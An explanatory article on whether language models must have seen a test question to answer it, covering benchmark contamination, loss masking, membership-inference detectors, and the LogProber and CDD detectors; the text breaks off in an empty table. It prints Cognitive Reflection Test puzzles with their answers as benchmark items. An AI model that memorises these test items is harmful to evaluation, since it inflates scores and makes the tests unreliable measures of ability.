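# Must a language model have seen a question to answer it correctly?

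## What it means for a model to have seen a question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers compare language models by the share they answer correctly. This comparison depends on the models not having seen the questions before. But language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks and their solutions circulate. Exposure means that all or part of a test question appeared in a model's training. Contamination is exposure that can make a score a poor measure of ability.

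A scarf costs €210 more than a hat, and the two together cost €220. How much does the hat cost? The answer is €5, though a hasty reader says €10. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used this question in *LogProber* because it rewords a famous problem about a bat and a ball from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short psychological questionnaire. The same reply, "€5", could come from a model that solved the equation, one that carried over the solution to the bat-and-ball problem, which is all over the web, or one that had the scarf question and its answer in its training data.

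Occasionally a model's output is enough to show that it has seen a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models released without fine-tuning for conversation), which kept writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with reference answers that were not in the input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. Reciting an item this way is about the strongest evidence that a model has seen it. Failing to recite an item is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen it, since a model can train on an item without becoming able to recite it.

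Knowing that a model was exposed to a question does not establish why it answered correctly. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built four-option programming tasks whose correct answers depended on arbitrary facts that a model could not work out through skill. Singh then trained models on those facts for half of the tasks, repeating each training record 32 times. Accuracy on those tasks rose from the guessing rate of about 25% to between 28% and 36%, so most answers were still wrong. The size of the gain is specific to this set-up because Singh applied the added weights at a fraction of full strength.

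### How a model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given probability 1 scores 0, one given probability one half scores about −0.69, and one given probability one in a hundred scores about −4.6. Scores closer to zero therefore mean higher probabilities. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

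Slightly lower probabilities for individual tokens can make a model much less likely to reproduce a whole passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. A model that gives each of 256 tokens a probability of 0.999 reproduces the passage 77% of the time. If a third of those probabilities fall to 0.95, which is still high, the figure drops to about 1%.

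Now write Q for the tokens of the question and A for the tokens of its answer. Because the sum runs token by token, it splits cleanly at the point where the answer begins:

log p(Q, A) = log p(Q) + log p(A | Q)

The term log p(Q) measures how well the model predicts the question's wording (question familiarity). The term log p(A | Q) measures how probable the answer is under the model, given the question. A test score depends on the model's behaviour after Q, because the evaluator supplies the question.

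In an invented example, the scarf question has a log probability of −60 (thirty tokens at −2 each) and its answer has one of −3, a chance of one in twenty, so the total is −63. If training raises only the answer's log probability, to −0.1, the model gives that answer nine times in ten, but the total rises only to −60.1. If training raises only the question's, to −5, the total rises to −8, but the answer is no more likely than before. When the question is long and the answer is short, the total mostly reflects how familiar the model is with the question.

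Both terms differ from p(A), the probability of the answer with no prompt at all. A text is unlikely to begin with "The hat costs €5", so a model can give that sentence a tiny p(A) even when its p(A | Q) is near one. Some other answers score well after a question only because they are common strings that score well anywhere. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, correct for this by reweighing each answer option according to how likely it was in the task's general context, before the particular question. They also point out that p(A | Q) is the probability of one exact string. "€5" and "five euros" split the probability of the same answer, so the right answer can be the most probable overall even if no single wording of it scores very high.

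### Leaving tokens out of the training target

Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token of a text. Fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually does not. The training quantity, or loss, in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), amounts to

L = −Σ wⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where the weight wⱼ is 1 for tokens of the desired reply and 0 for tokens of the user's prompt. Setting a weight to 0 is called loss masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the practical reason: a chat model has to answer users' questions and has no need to predict them, and training on prompts can lead it to memorise them. Singh masked the prompts too.

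A model isn't trained to predict a masked token, but the token stays in the input and still affects the model's predictions of later tokens. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on statements about invented authors, with the authors' names masked. When they asked the model about the authors, 4.1% of its replies contained a name, compared with 34.3% after training on every token. The model still learned facts about the authors, getting 20.8% of the answers fully right, compared with 28.2% after training on every token and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

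Masking also leaves a visible gap in what a model can recite. Hans and colleagues trained a model 50 times on the same 2,000 Wikipedia passages with every third token masked. Its reproductions first differed from the originals at a masked token in 94.1% of cases. Tests for whether a passage had been in training worked only slightly less well on models trained with such masks. But most tokens of each passage remained in the training target, and a detector could use those. If every token of a question were masked, a detector would have no such tokens to use.

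### What "seen" can mean

With these tools, the scarf item can enter training in at least six ways. The last column of the table gives the quantity that training directly increases.

| Kind of exposure | Text in training | Tokens in the target | Pushed up directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer together (question-answer training) | The scarf question, then "The hat costs €5" | All | log p(Q) and log p(A given Q) |
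| Question alone (question-only training) | The scarf question | The question's | log p(Q) |
| Answer with the question as context (answer-given-question training) | The scarf question, masked, then "The hat costs €5" | The answer's | log p(A given Q) |
| Answer alone (isolated-answer exposure) | "The hat costs €5" | The answer's | log p(A) |
| Paraphrase | "Hat and scarf come to €220, the scarf being €210 dearer. What is the hat's price? €5" | All | The same two terms, for the reworded question |
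| Fact without a question | A shop's price list: hat €5, scarf €215 | All | The log-probability of the price list |

Answer-given-question training is easily confused with isolated-answer exposure. Yax and colleagues even call the former "answer-only", although the question is present on every pass. The difference matters because raising p(A) need not raise p(A | Q). In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large on the reference summaries of three test sets, without the documents they summarised, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary training data. It scored below models that had only been fine-tuned. However, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes base models that learned to follow instructions from replies with no instructions attached. Training on replies alone can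 therefore teach a model to respond to instructions in general, but it is less clear whether it can teach a model to link a particular answer to a particular question.

Researchers disagree about whether seeing a test question without its answer counts as contamination. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, note that the field has no unified definition of the term. Palavalli and colleagues generally do not count a test set's inputs as contamination when the answers are missing, though they expect such exposure to improve scores somewhat. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) had already listed this exposure as "input contamination" and warned of problems downstream.

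*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of exposure to test data by pretraining small GPT-2 models from scratch. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the score (word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100) was 9.1 without exposure, 9.8 with the input texts in training and 11.5 with prompts and answers added. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy was 48% without exposure, 55% with the inputs alone and only 51% with prompts and answers added. The models were so weak that these results show little more than that inputs alone can change a score.

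In that experiment, Jiang and colleagues included the answer options in the "text" condition for MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. The model therefore trained on the words of the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, with nothing marking which was correct. For any multiple-choice test, "question alone" may or may not include the options, so researchers need to specify which they mean.

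*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) offers a workable way to separate paraphrases from source texts, which is to ask whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase of the item, so the paper classes the paraphrase with the item itself. It would not have prevented exposure to the price list, which existed independently of the test. The paper still treats source texts as a possible source of contamination, depending on what the test is for. A model that recalls the price list has bypassed the task if the scarf item is meant to test arithmetic, but it has shown the intended ability if a question is meant to test knowledge of prices.

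### An answer without its question

The identity suggests a consequence that an experiment can test. If answer-given-question training raises only log p(A | Q), a model could learn to answer "€5" reliably to the scarf question while still assigning the question's wording as low a probability as it would any new sentence. Capable models already give right answers to improbable questions when users type something nobody has typed before. An evaluator needs to know whether training on the test item itself can leave a model in that same state.

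The identity doesn't settle this, because it only describes how the two terms add up at any one moment. The same parameters produce both terms, so adjusting the parameters to improve one may change the other. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives the terms separate weights in the loss, one for the prompt and one for the response. Question-answer training sets both weights to 1, answer-given-question training sets the prompt weight to 0, and question-only training sets the response weight to 0.

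Their results show that the prompt and response terms are not independent. After training on responses only, the models predicted the prompts in their own training data less well than before, although no prompt token had been in the target. Training on prompts only, with a large and varied dataset, improved the models on four of five benchmarks, although no response had been in the target. Those runs covered many thousands of different instructions, so the effects could differ for a handful of test items repeated many times.

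The phrase "knowing an answer without knowing the question" comes from the fine-tuning experiment by Yax and colleagues. It means that the model gives the answer when shown the question but cannot predict the question's wording. The question may still have been in the training data. In answer-given-question training, the model saw the question every time but never had to produce it.

### Members and non-members

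To find out what trace exposure leaves in a model, experimenters need to know for certain which items it was trained on. They usually put some test items, called members, into the training data and hold back comparable ones, called non-members. A detector then scores each item, often using log-probabilities, and the experimenters check whether members score higher.

The standard summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.5 and 0.1, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

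A high detection score is weak evidence of exposure unless the two groups were otherwise alike. The same audio study compared training clips from one dataset with training clips from another. The model had been trained on both groups, yet the detectors reached an AUROC of 100% on some pairs by telling the datasets apart. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this problem by stopping a model's pretraining partway and comparing texts it had already processed with texts due later in the same shuffled stream. Classifiers given only the texts found no difference between the groups, and existing detectors had limited success even with access to the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that most methods perform near chance when both groups come from the same source. These findings concern pretraining text, which a model typically processes only once or twice. Exposure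 is far easier to detect in the fine-tuning experiments, which repeat each item dozens of times.

A good AUROC also doesn't show whether a model was trained on a particular question. AUROC is an average over all pairs of seen and unseen questions, so a detector with a good score can still flag many questions that were never in training. To conclude that a model trained on the scarf question, an evaluator needs a detector that rarely raises a false alarm and a rough idea of how common exposure was.

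## A fine-tuning experiment that separates questions from answers

Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on seven puzzles in three ways. One copy trained on the questions together with their answers, and another on the questions alone. A third saw the questions as context but was trained to predict only the answers. A control copy had the same fine-tuning without the puzzles. They measured how well each copy predicted the wording of the questions and how accurately it answered them. The copy trained on the questions alone predicted their wording well but answered no better than the control. The copy trained to predict only the answers answered well but predicted the wording of the questions badly.

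### Seven puzzles in old and new wording

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose first three items Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a tempting answer that is wrong. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball. *Low Cognitive Impulsivity Is Associated with Better Gain and Loss Learning*, a psychology study that gave people the test, lists 10 cents as the intuitive answer and 5 cents as the correct one. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Other psychologists later extended the test, and Yax and colleagues used seven items.

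Yax and colleagues wanted some questions that their model had almost certainly trained on and some that it could not have. For the first kind, they used the original items, because there are very few of them and people have quoted them very often in papers and on forums. For the second, they took reworded versions from an earlier study of reasoning in humans and machines. The model they used, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 7B, finished training well before those versions appeared.

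| Original item | Answer | Reworded item | Answer | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball cost £1.10; the bat costs £1 more | 5p | Scarf and hat cost €220; the scarf costs €210 more | €5 | €10 |
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes; how long for 100 machines and 100 widgets? | 5 minutes | 8 carpenters repair 8 tables in 8 hours; how long for 80 carpenters and 80 tables? | 8 hours | 80 hours |
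| Lily pads double daily and fill a lake in 48 days; when was it half full? | 47 days | A fire doubles hourly and burns a forest in 40 hours; when was half burnt? | 39 hours | 20 hours |
| Two people drink a barrel in 6 and 12 days; how long together? | 4 days | Two people clean a house in 3 and 6 hours; how long together? | 2 hours | 4.5 hours |
| A pupil has the 15th highest and 15th lowest mark; how big is the class? | 29 | A runner finishes 100th from the top and from the bottom; how many ran? | 199 | 200 |
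| A man buys a pig for £60, sells at £70, buys back at £80, sells at £90; what profit? | £20 | A woman does the same with a car at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| £8,000 in shares falls 50%, then rises 75% | £7,000 | $10,000 in bitcoin falls 50%, then rises 80% | $9,000 | $13,000 |

The new versions keep the structure of each puzzle and change the story and the numbers. A model that repeated the answers to the originals would get six of the seven wrong, all but the scarf puzzle, where the answer is again a 5. But a model could have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle from the many explanations of the originals online, so the problems are not entirely new even though the wording is.

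Such puzzles were hard for models of this generation. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, published in 2023, tested a series of models on 150 of them. The early and small models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor the tempting error. For example, GPT-1 answered one question about a length of time with "a lot". Larger models began to make the tempting errors, which disappeared in ChatGPT. The weakness of Llama 1 7B was useful to Yax and colleagues because they could not have seen training improve the accuracy of a model that already solved all seven puzzles.

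### Four training conditions

All four copies trained on the Alpaca data, which contains 52,000 instructions with replies from an OpenAI model. Training adjusted all of the model's weights and went through the data three times. In the conditions that included the puzzles, the model trained on each puzzle 30 times in all, but the puzzles made up only about one in 750 training examples.

Each Alpaca example has an instruction field and a reply field, and the standard training code computes the loss only on the reply. Yax and colleagues could therefore choose which tokens the model learned to predict by moving text between the fields. For question-answer training, they put both the question and the answer in the reply field. For question-only training, they put only the question there. For answer-given-question training, they put the question in the instruction field and the answer in the reply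 field. Bold text in the table marks the tokens the model was trained to predict.

| Condition | The scarf item in the training data |
|---|---|
| Standard training (the control) | Absent |
| Question-answer training | **A scarf costs €210 more than a hat, and the two together cost €220. How much does the hat cost? The hat costs €5.** |
| Question-only training | **A scarf costs €210 more than a hat, and the two together cost €220. How much does the hat cost?** |
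| Answer-given-question training | A scarf costs €210 more than a hat, and the two together cost €220. How much does the hat cost? **The hat costs €5.** |

They also dropped the fixed headings that Alpaca normally puts around each field. With the headings, the model might have learned to predict the scarf question only after a heading, and a test that presented the question with nothing before it could have missed this.

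Question-answer training and answer-given-question training show the model the same words, but they differ in which predictions they correct. At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers that it uses both to predict the next token and to supply information to the computations at later positions. If the model gives "€5" a low probability, training adjusts the weights in every computation that contributed to that prediction, including those at "scarf" and "€210". These adjustments make the words of the question more useful for reaching the answer. But answer-given-question training does not penalize the model for failing to predict that "costs" comes after "scarf", so any improvement in predicting the question can only be a side effect of learning to predict the answer.

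Fine-tuning usually excludes the prompt from the loss, so if a developer let test items slip into a fine-tuning set in the usual format, the model would be trained to predict their answers given the questions.

### The Safe Score

Yax and colleagues measure how familiar a question is to a model by tracking how the log-probabilities add up along it. They illustrate this with the opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. In a familiar translation, "When half way through the journey of our life", the first few words are hard to predict, but once the model has enough of them it predicts the rest with near certainty, so the running total levels off. In a paraphrase that begins "Once at the middle of the voyage", the total keeps changing with each new word.

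The June 2025 version of the paper summarizes that shape in a single number, the Safe Score. To avoid minus signs, let a token's surprise be its log-probability with the sign flipped. Low surprise means the model predicted the token well. The table works through two invented questions of five tokens each.

| Step | Unfamiliar question | Familiar question |
|---|---|---|
| Take each token's surprise | 5, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
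| Sort from smallest to largest | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 5 |
| Divide by the number of tokens | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 1 |
| Keep a running total | 0.4, 0.8, 1.4, 2, 3 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 1.08 |
| Add up the running totals (the area under the curve) | 7.6 | 1.28 |
| Take the natural logarithm (the Safe Score) | 2.03 | 0.25 |

A low score indicates that the question is familiar to the model. Yax and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a likely sign of contamination, a threshold they chose from their experiments. The method therefore flags the familiar question and treats the unfamiliar one as safe.

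The sorting step matters because even a memorised question has a few tokens at the start that nothing could have predicted. Write the sorted surprises as s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Each one goes into its own running total and all the later ones, so the area comes to

area = Σ ((n − i + 1) / n) × sᵢ

The least surprising token has a weight of 1, and the most surprising has a weight of 1/n. In the familiar question above, the opening token has a surprise of 5 but adds only 1 to the area. A low score therefore requires most tokens to be easy to predict, but one or two can be very hard.

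The paper is inconsistent about the sort order. Its prose puts the low values first and the high ones last, as in the table, but its pseudocode sorts the raw log-probabilities in ascending order. Since these are negative, the most surprising token would come first. With that order, the familiar question would have an area of 5.2 and a score of 1.65, and the method would no longer flag it. The order in the prose fits the stated aim, which is to give a small area to a question whose curve goes flat.

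Dividing by n does not fully correct for length. If every token has the same surprise c, the area is c(n + 1)/2, which grows with the number of tokens. To fall below the threshold, a five-token question needs a probability of about 0.40 per token, a 30-token question about 0.84, and a 60-token question about 0.91. The method can therefore flag a short question but not an equally familiar long one, so scores can be compared fairly only between questions of similar length.

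### Familiarity and accuracy come apart

Yax and colleagues first scored the puzzles on Llama 1 7B as Meta had released it. The original puzzles averaged −0.40 and the reworded ones 2.64. For a 30-token question whose tokens were all equally surprising to the model, a score of −0.40 would mean that the model gave each token a probability of about 0.96, and a score of 2.64 would mean about 0.40.

Exposure is not the only possible explanation for the large gap. Some of the reworded items are slightly awkward in English, and awkward phrasing is harder to predict whether or not a model has trained on it. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the original items are about a tenth longer in total, which would tend to raise their scores.

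Fine-tuning removes both worries because it lets researchers compare the same questions with and without exposure. The reworded items had an average score of 2.98 after standard training and −0.83 after question-answer training. For the imaginary 30-token question, that would be a change from about 0.28 per token to about 0.97. Yax and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference and for the one between old and new items. They describe accuracy after question-answer training as very high and the control's accuracy as average.

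The two remaining conditions separate familiarity from accuracy. In the conditions so far, the two rise together, so an evaluator might use either as a proxy for the other.

After question-only training, LogProber strongly flagged the puzzles because the model had learned to predict their wording. The model's accuracy did not increase, although it could now recite questions such as "How much does the hat cost?" In the notation of the previous section, log p(Q) had risen, but log p(A | Q) had not risen enough to change the answers.

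Answer-given-question training had the reverse effect. Accuracy was high, as it was after question-answer training, but the model still assigned the questions low probability, and LogProber found no sign of contamination. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer by heart "without knowing the question itself".

The confusion over the sorting order doesn't undermine this finding, because an earlier version of the paper found the same pattern across the training conditions without the Safe Score. That version fitted an exponential curve to the running total of log-probabilities and used the level at which the curve flattened and how quickly it got there.

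The control's score of 2.98 is slightly above the 2.64 measured on the same reworded items before any fine-tuning, so ordinary Alpaca training may have made the questions a little harder to predict. That would agree with Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that training on responses alone made models worse at predicting prompts. With only seven items, the difference could also be noise.

### How much seven puzzles can establish

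The finding about answers is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't need a large sample. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the view that a model can give a memorised answer only if it can also predict the question, and Yax and colleagues have up to seven. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in models that companies release. All seven puzzles went through the same training run in each condition, so the statistical tests measure how consistent the effect was from puzzle to puzzle. They give almost no information about how it would vary with another model or training recipe. Yax and colleagues later tested a larger and newer model on items from MMLU and a coding benchmark, but only with question-answer training and a control.

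The finding about questions is weaker because it reports no effect. If each puzzle counts once, learning to solve one more would raise the model's score by 14 percentage points, and with so few items that gain could not be distinguished from luck. The design may also have worked against an improvement. Fine-tuning examples usually end with a marker for the end of the text. If the question-only examples had this marker right after the question, the model was learning to stop where it should have answered. Llama 1 7B was also poor at solving puzzles, so it could do little with a familiar question if it had never seen the answer. Yax and colleagues found that 30 repetitions of a question did not noticeably help this model. This does not show that questions without answers are harmless in general, especially since Chatterjee and colleagues got gains from training on a large and varied set of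 prompts alone.

Thirty repetitions is also a lot. The reworded puzzles ended up with a lower average score than the originals had after pretraining, even though the originals are among the most quoted puzzles on the web. This much repetition makes exposure easier to detect, but it should make questions harder to separate from answers, because it gives the question's wording more chances to leak into the model's predictions as a side effect of training on the answer.

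The experiment does not show whether the answers taught the model a fixed reply to each question or something about how to solve such puzzles. Memorisation is much more likely, given seven examples and 30 repetitions, but both would produce the same answers on the seven training items. Changing the numbers could distinguish them. If the scarf cost €310 more than the hat and the two cost €330 together, the hat would cost €10, but a model that had only memorised the original answer would presumably still answer €5.

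### The question was there all along

In answer-given-question training, the scarf question was masked but present on all 30 occasions. The seven puzzles had seven different answers, and the model could use only the question to determine when to give "€5" and when to give "199". After training, it must have been responding to something in the scarf question that distinguished it from the marathon question. This may have been as little as the word "scarf". In that limited sense the model recognised the question, even though it couldn't have recited it.

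LogProber uses the probability of each next word to measure how well a model can recite a question. A model can fail that test and still respond to the question in a highly specific way once the whole question is in its input. People show the same gap. An actor can know a line by heart but know the cue before it only well enough to come in on time. Yax and colleagues are right that a trainer can choose which tokens a model learns from and that nobody can do this with a person. They therefore take their result as a sign that language models learn very differently from humans, but the state the model ends up in seems less foreign than they suggest.

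The experiment shows that a model can answer a question correctly because it was trained on that item and still be unable to predict the question's wording. It doesn't show that a model can memorise the answer to a question it has never encountered, because none of the conditions tested that. Training a model on the answer alone would test it, and some experiments on translation models come closer to doing so.

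The control, included as a baseline, was the only one of the four models not exposed to the reworded puzzles or their answers, yet its accuracy was average rather than zero. Its few correct answers are more direct evidence on whether a model must have seen a question than any result from the answer-given-question condition. They don't settle the question, because Llama had certainly trained on the original puzzles, and the reworded ones are similar.

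### Reading a Safe Score on an unknown model

Suppose a model with an unknown training history answers the scarf question correctly. If its Safe Score is −0.8, it has probably trained on the question's wording. It may have trained on the answer too, or it may have trained on the question alone and worked out the answer. If the score is 2.9, the model may never have trained on the item, or it may have had 30 rounds of answer-given-question training. LogProber cannot distinguish these last two histories, although the difference matters when judging what the model can do.

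Yax and colleagues think the blind spot is tolerable. They argue that in pretraining a model learns to predict every token, so seeing a test item with its answer will always make the question familiar, and a high Safe Score is good evidence that the item was absent. Training on answers given their questions happens in fine-tuning, where open developers often publish their data and the sets are small enough to search. This argument works for a model like Alpaca. But if a developer keeps the fine-tuning data private, a high Safe Score can't rule out that the model memorised the answer in the most direct way, by being trained to produce it when given the question.

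Masking may also not reliably keep a question unfamiliar. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and is not explicitly aimed at making the questions more probable. Many of the training questions became more probable anyway, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers could not say why. This doesn't contradict the result on the seven puzzles, because the training method was different, but it suggests that a model can sometimes learn the wording of questions it was never trained to predict. If so, a question-based detector might catch more than Yax and colleagues' experiment implies.

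One remedy is to examine the answer as well as the question. A model that had answer-given-question training should give "€5" with near certainty, which would distinguish it from a model like the control. Yax and colleagues expect examining both to help, but they note that a capable model can be just as certain of an answer it has worked out. They suspect that evaluators may eventually need to look at the model's internal activations as well as its output probabilities.

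## Confident answers and familiar questions on MMLU and coding tasks

Yax and colleagues point out that many models, when asked for the next character in the sequence 17817817817817817, will answer "8" with very high probability, although it is very unlikely that any of them trained on this question. The pattern is in the prompt, and the model only has to continue it. They call a response confident when the model gives it a high probability, whereas contamination is a property of the model and comes from its training data. A model that trained on a question with its answer will usually give that answer a high probability, but so will a model that can work the answer out. We therefore can't tell from a high log p(A | Q) which of the two happened.

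LogProber examines the question because a model can rarely infer the wording of a question it has not seen, though it can often infer the answer. The 178 sequence is a slightly awkward example, because after a few digits a model can predict most of the question too. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that strongly patterned questions still get higher Safe Scores than questions from the training data, since the running total takes longer to level off.

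### How CDD detects repeated answers

The best-known answer-based detector is CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, which Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generalization or Memorization*. It needs only a model's text, so evaluators can use it on models whose probabilities they can't see. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate the greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step.
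2. Sample 50 more answers with some randomness.
3. Count how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each sample into the greedy answer.
4. Call a sample a near-copy if that count is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample. Lengths stop counting at 100 tokens, so the limit is never more than five edits.
5. Flag the item if more than 1% of the samples are near-copies.

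One near-copy in 50 samples is 2%, so a single one meets the threshold. This low threshold makes sense for long answers. If a model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.95, the chance that a sample reproduces a particular run of 100 tokens is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Dong and colleagues infer that a model that keeps producing the same long text has most likely memorised it.

Dong and colleagues tested CDD on four models of about 7 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on programming and mathematics problems. CDD classified 71% of cases correctly in each domain. Detectors based on token probabilities did little better than chance, but the researchers used the probabilities of the answer's tokens given the question, so they did not compare CDD with a measure of question familiarity.

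Their results for ChatGPT show how hard it is to keep confidence from affecting the measurement. Using a stricter rule on the newer of two ChatGPT versions, they flagged 41% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and none of 90 problems published after its training data ended. But ChatGPT solved 72% of HumanEval and only 8% of the recent problems, and a model is unlikely to repeat the same program when it can't solve the task. Rewriting the HumanEval tasks and translating their instructions was a better control, because ChatGPT still solved 47% of them while the flagged share fell to 11%.

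Models also repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to any test item. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step of a reply. The training that turns a base model into an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five, and MMLU was among the tasks they tested. They found no consistent link between how predictable a prompt's wording was and how narrow the replies were. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), including three of CDD's inventors, report in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning can make outputs nearly deterministic even on problems outside the training set.

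### The comparison on Qwen2.5

Yax and colleagues compared the two detectors on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They put 100 copies each of 100 MMLU test items, with answers, into the question-answer fine-tuning data and held back another 100 items. They did the same with BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that involve writing a Python function to meet written instructions. Training went through the data five times, so the model was trained on each included item 500 times, compared with 30 for the reworded puzzles.

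Yax and colleagues call the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in their main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in figure captions and an appendix heading. They more likely used the larger one. They say they trained only a small set of added weights because this model was "a lot larger" than the 7-billion-parameter model in their other experiments.

They repeated the comparison at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were members, and recall is the share of members that the detector flagged.

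| Test | Learning rate | CDD precision | CDD recall | LogProber precision | LogProber recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BigCodeBench | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

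On MMLU, CDD flagged all 200 items at every learning rate. Yax and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a strong model would be confident on MMLU whether or not it had seen the items. The set-up all but guaranteed the result, though Qwen2.5 may well have been confident too. The fine-tuned models tended to keep writing after their answer, so Yax and colleagues cut each MMLU answer to a single character. With one-character answers, CDD flags an item if just one of 50 samples matches the greedy answer. A model guessing evenly among four letters would match a quarter of the time, and its chance of no match in 50 samples is 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million. So CDD would have flagged every item even if the model had been guessing. The stricter rule for ChatGPT, which requires more than 20% of samples to match exactly, would still flag about three-quarters of the items for such a model.

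BigCodeBench is the fairer test, because answers there could run to 100 tokens. At the middle learning rate, CDD flagged 93 of the 100 members but also 57 of the 100 held-out items. These false alarms increased with the learning rate, from 45 at the lowest rate to 69 at the highest, so the confidence Qwen2.5 already had can't fully explain them. Heavy fine-tuning on other items seems to have made the model's answers more uniform in general.

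### When the answer leaves a trace and the question doesn't

At the lowest learning rate, LogProber flagged only 13 of the 100 MMLU questions and one of the 100 coding tasks that were in the training data. CDD still flagged 97 of those coding tasks, but only 45 of the held-out ones, so training had clearly changed the answers to many of the tasks in the training data.

Yax and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that answers may be easier to retrieve than questions, because the model has little context when it predicts the first words of a question but has the whole question as a cue when it predicts the answer.

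The point about cues is plausible, but surprising first words can't explain much of the drop, because they have little effect on the Safe Score. Most of the wording must have remained at least somewhat hard to predict.

Some of the gap may come from the detectors' different thresholds. CDD needs one near-copy in 50 samples, whereas LogProber flags a question of 200 equally surprising tokens only if each has a probability of at least about 0.97. Light training could have made every coding question noticeably more familiar while bringing at most one below LogProber's threshold. An AUROC would have shown whether questions in the training set still scored lower than held-out ones, but Yax and colleagues report results only at the fixed threshold.

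Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found the opposite order in much smaller models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela fine-tuned them on questions with their answers and chose the best threshold for each detector. When Sela trained all the weights of the largest model for three passes on data with one copy of each GSM8K problem, the detector based on the question's wording identified every problem in the training data. CDD was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and needed ten copies of each problem to reach 96%.

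One of Sela's examples asks how many crayons Martha has after she loses half of her 18 and buys 20 more. The answer is 29. The largest model trained on ten copies of this problem and its solution, again over three passes. This time, training changed a number of weights equal to only 0.2% of the model's total. The model's greedy answer was 42 and a sampled one was 38. In this setup, using question familiarity to identify which problems were in the training data was 78% accurate, while using CDD was 51% accurate.

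So neither the question nor the answer always leaves the stronger trace. The results probably differ because the models differ in ability. Qwen2.5 could probably solve many of the coding tasks already, and light training may have been enough to make it settle on one solution. Sela's models could barely do arithmetic and had to memorise a whole solution before they would repeat it.

### Reading the two detectors together

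Yax and colleagues describe what each combination of question-based and answer-based results would suggest. They expect CDD to do much better than LogProber after answer-given-question training or question-only training, though they did not run that comparison. Their expectation for question-only training assumes that a model that has seen only the question should count as uncontaminated. The table lists their interpretations and other training histories that could produce the same results.

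| Question familiar? | Answers uniform? | Compatible training histories |
|---|---|---|
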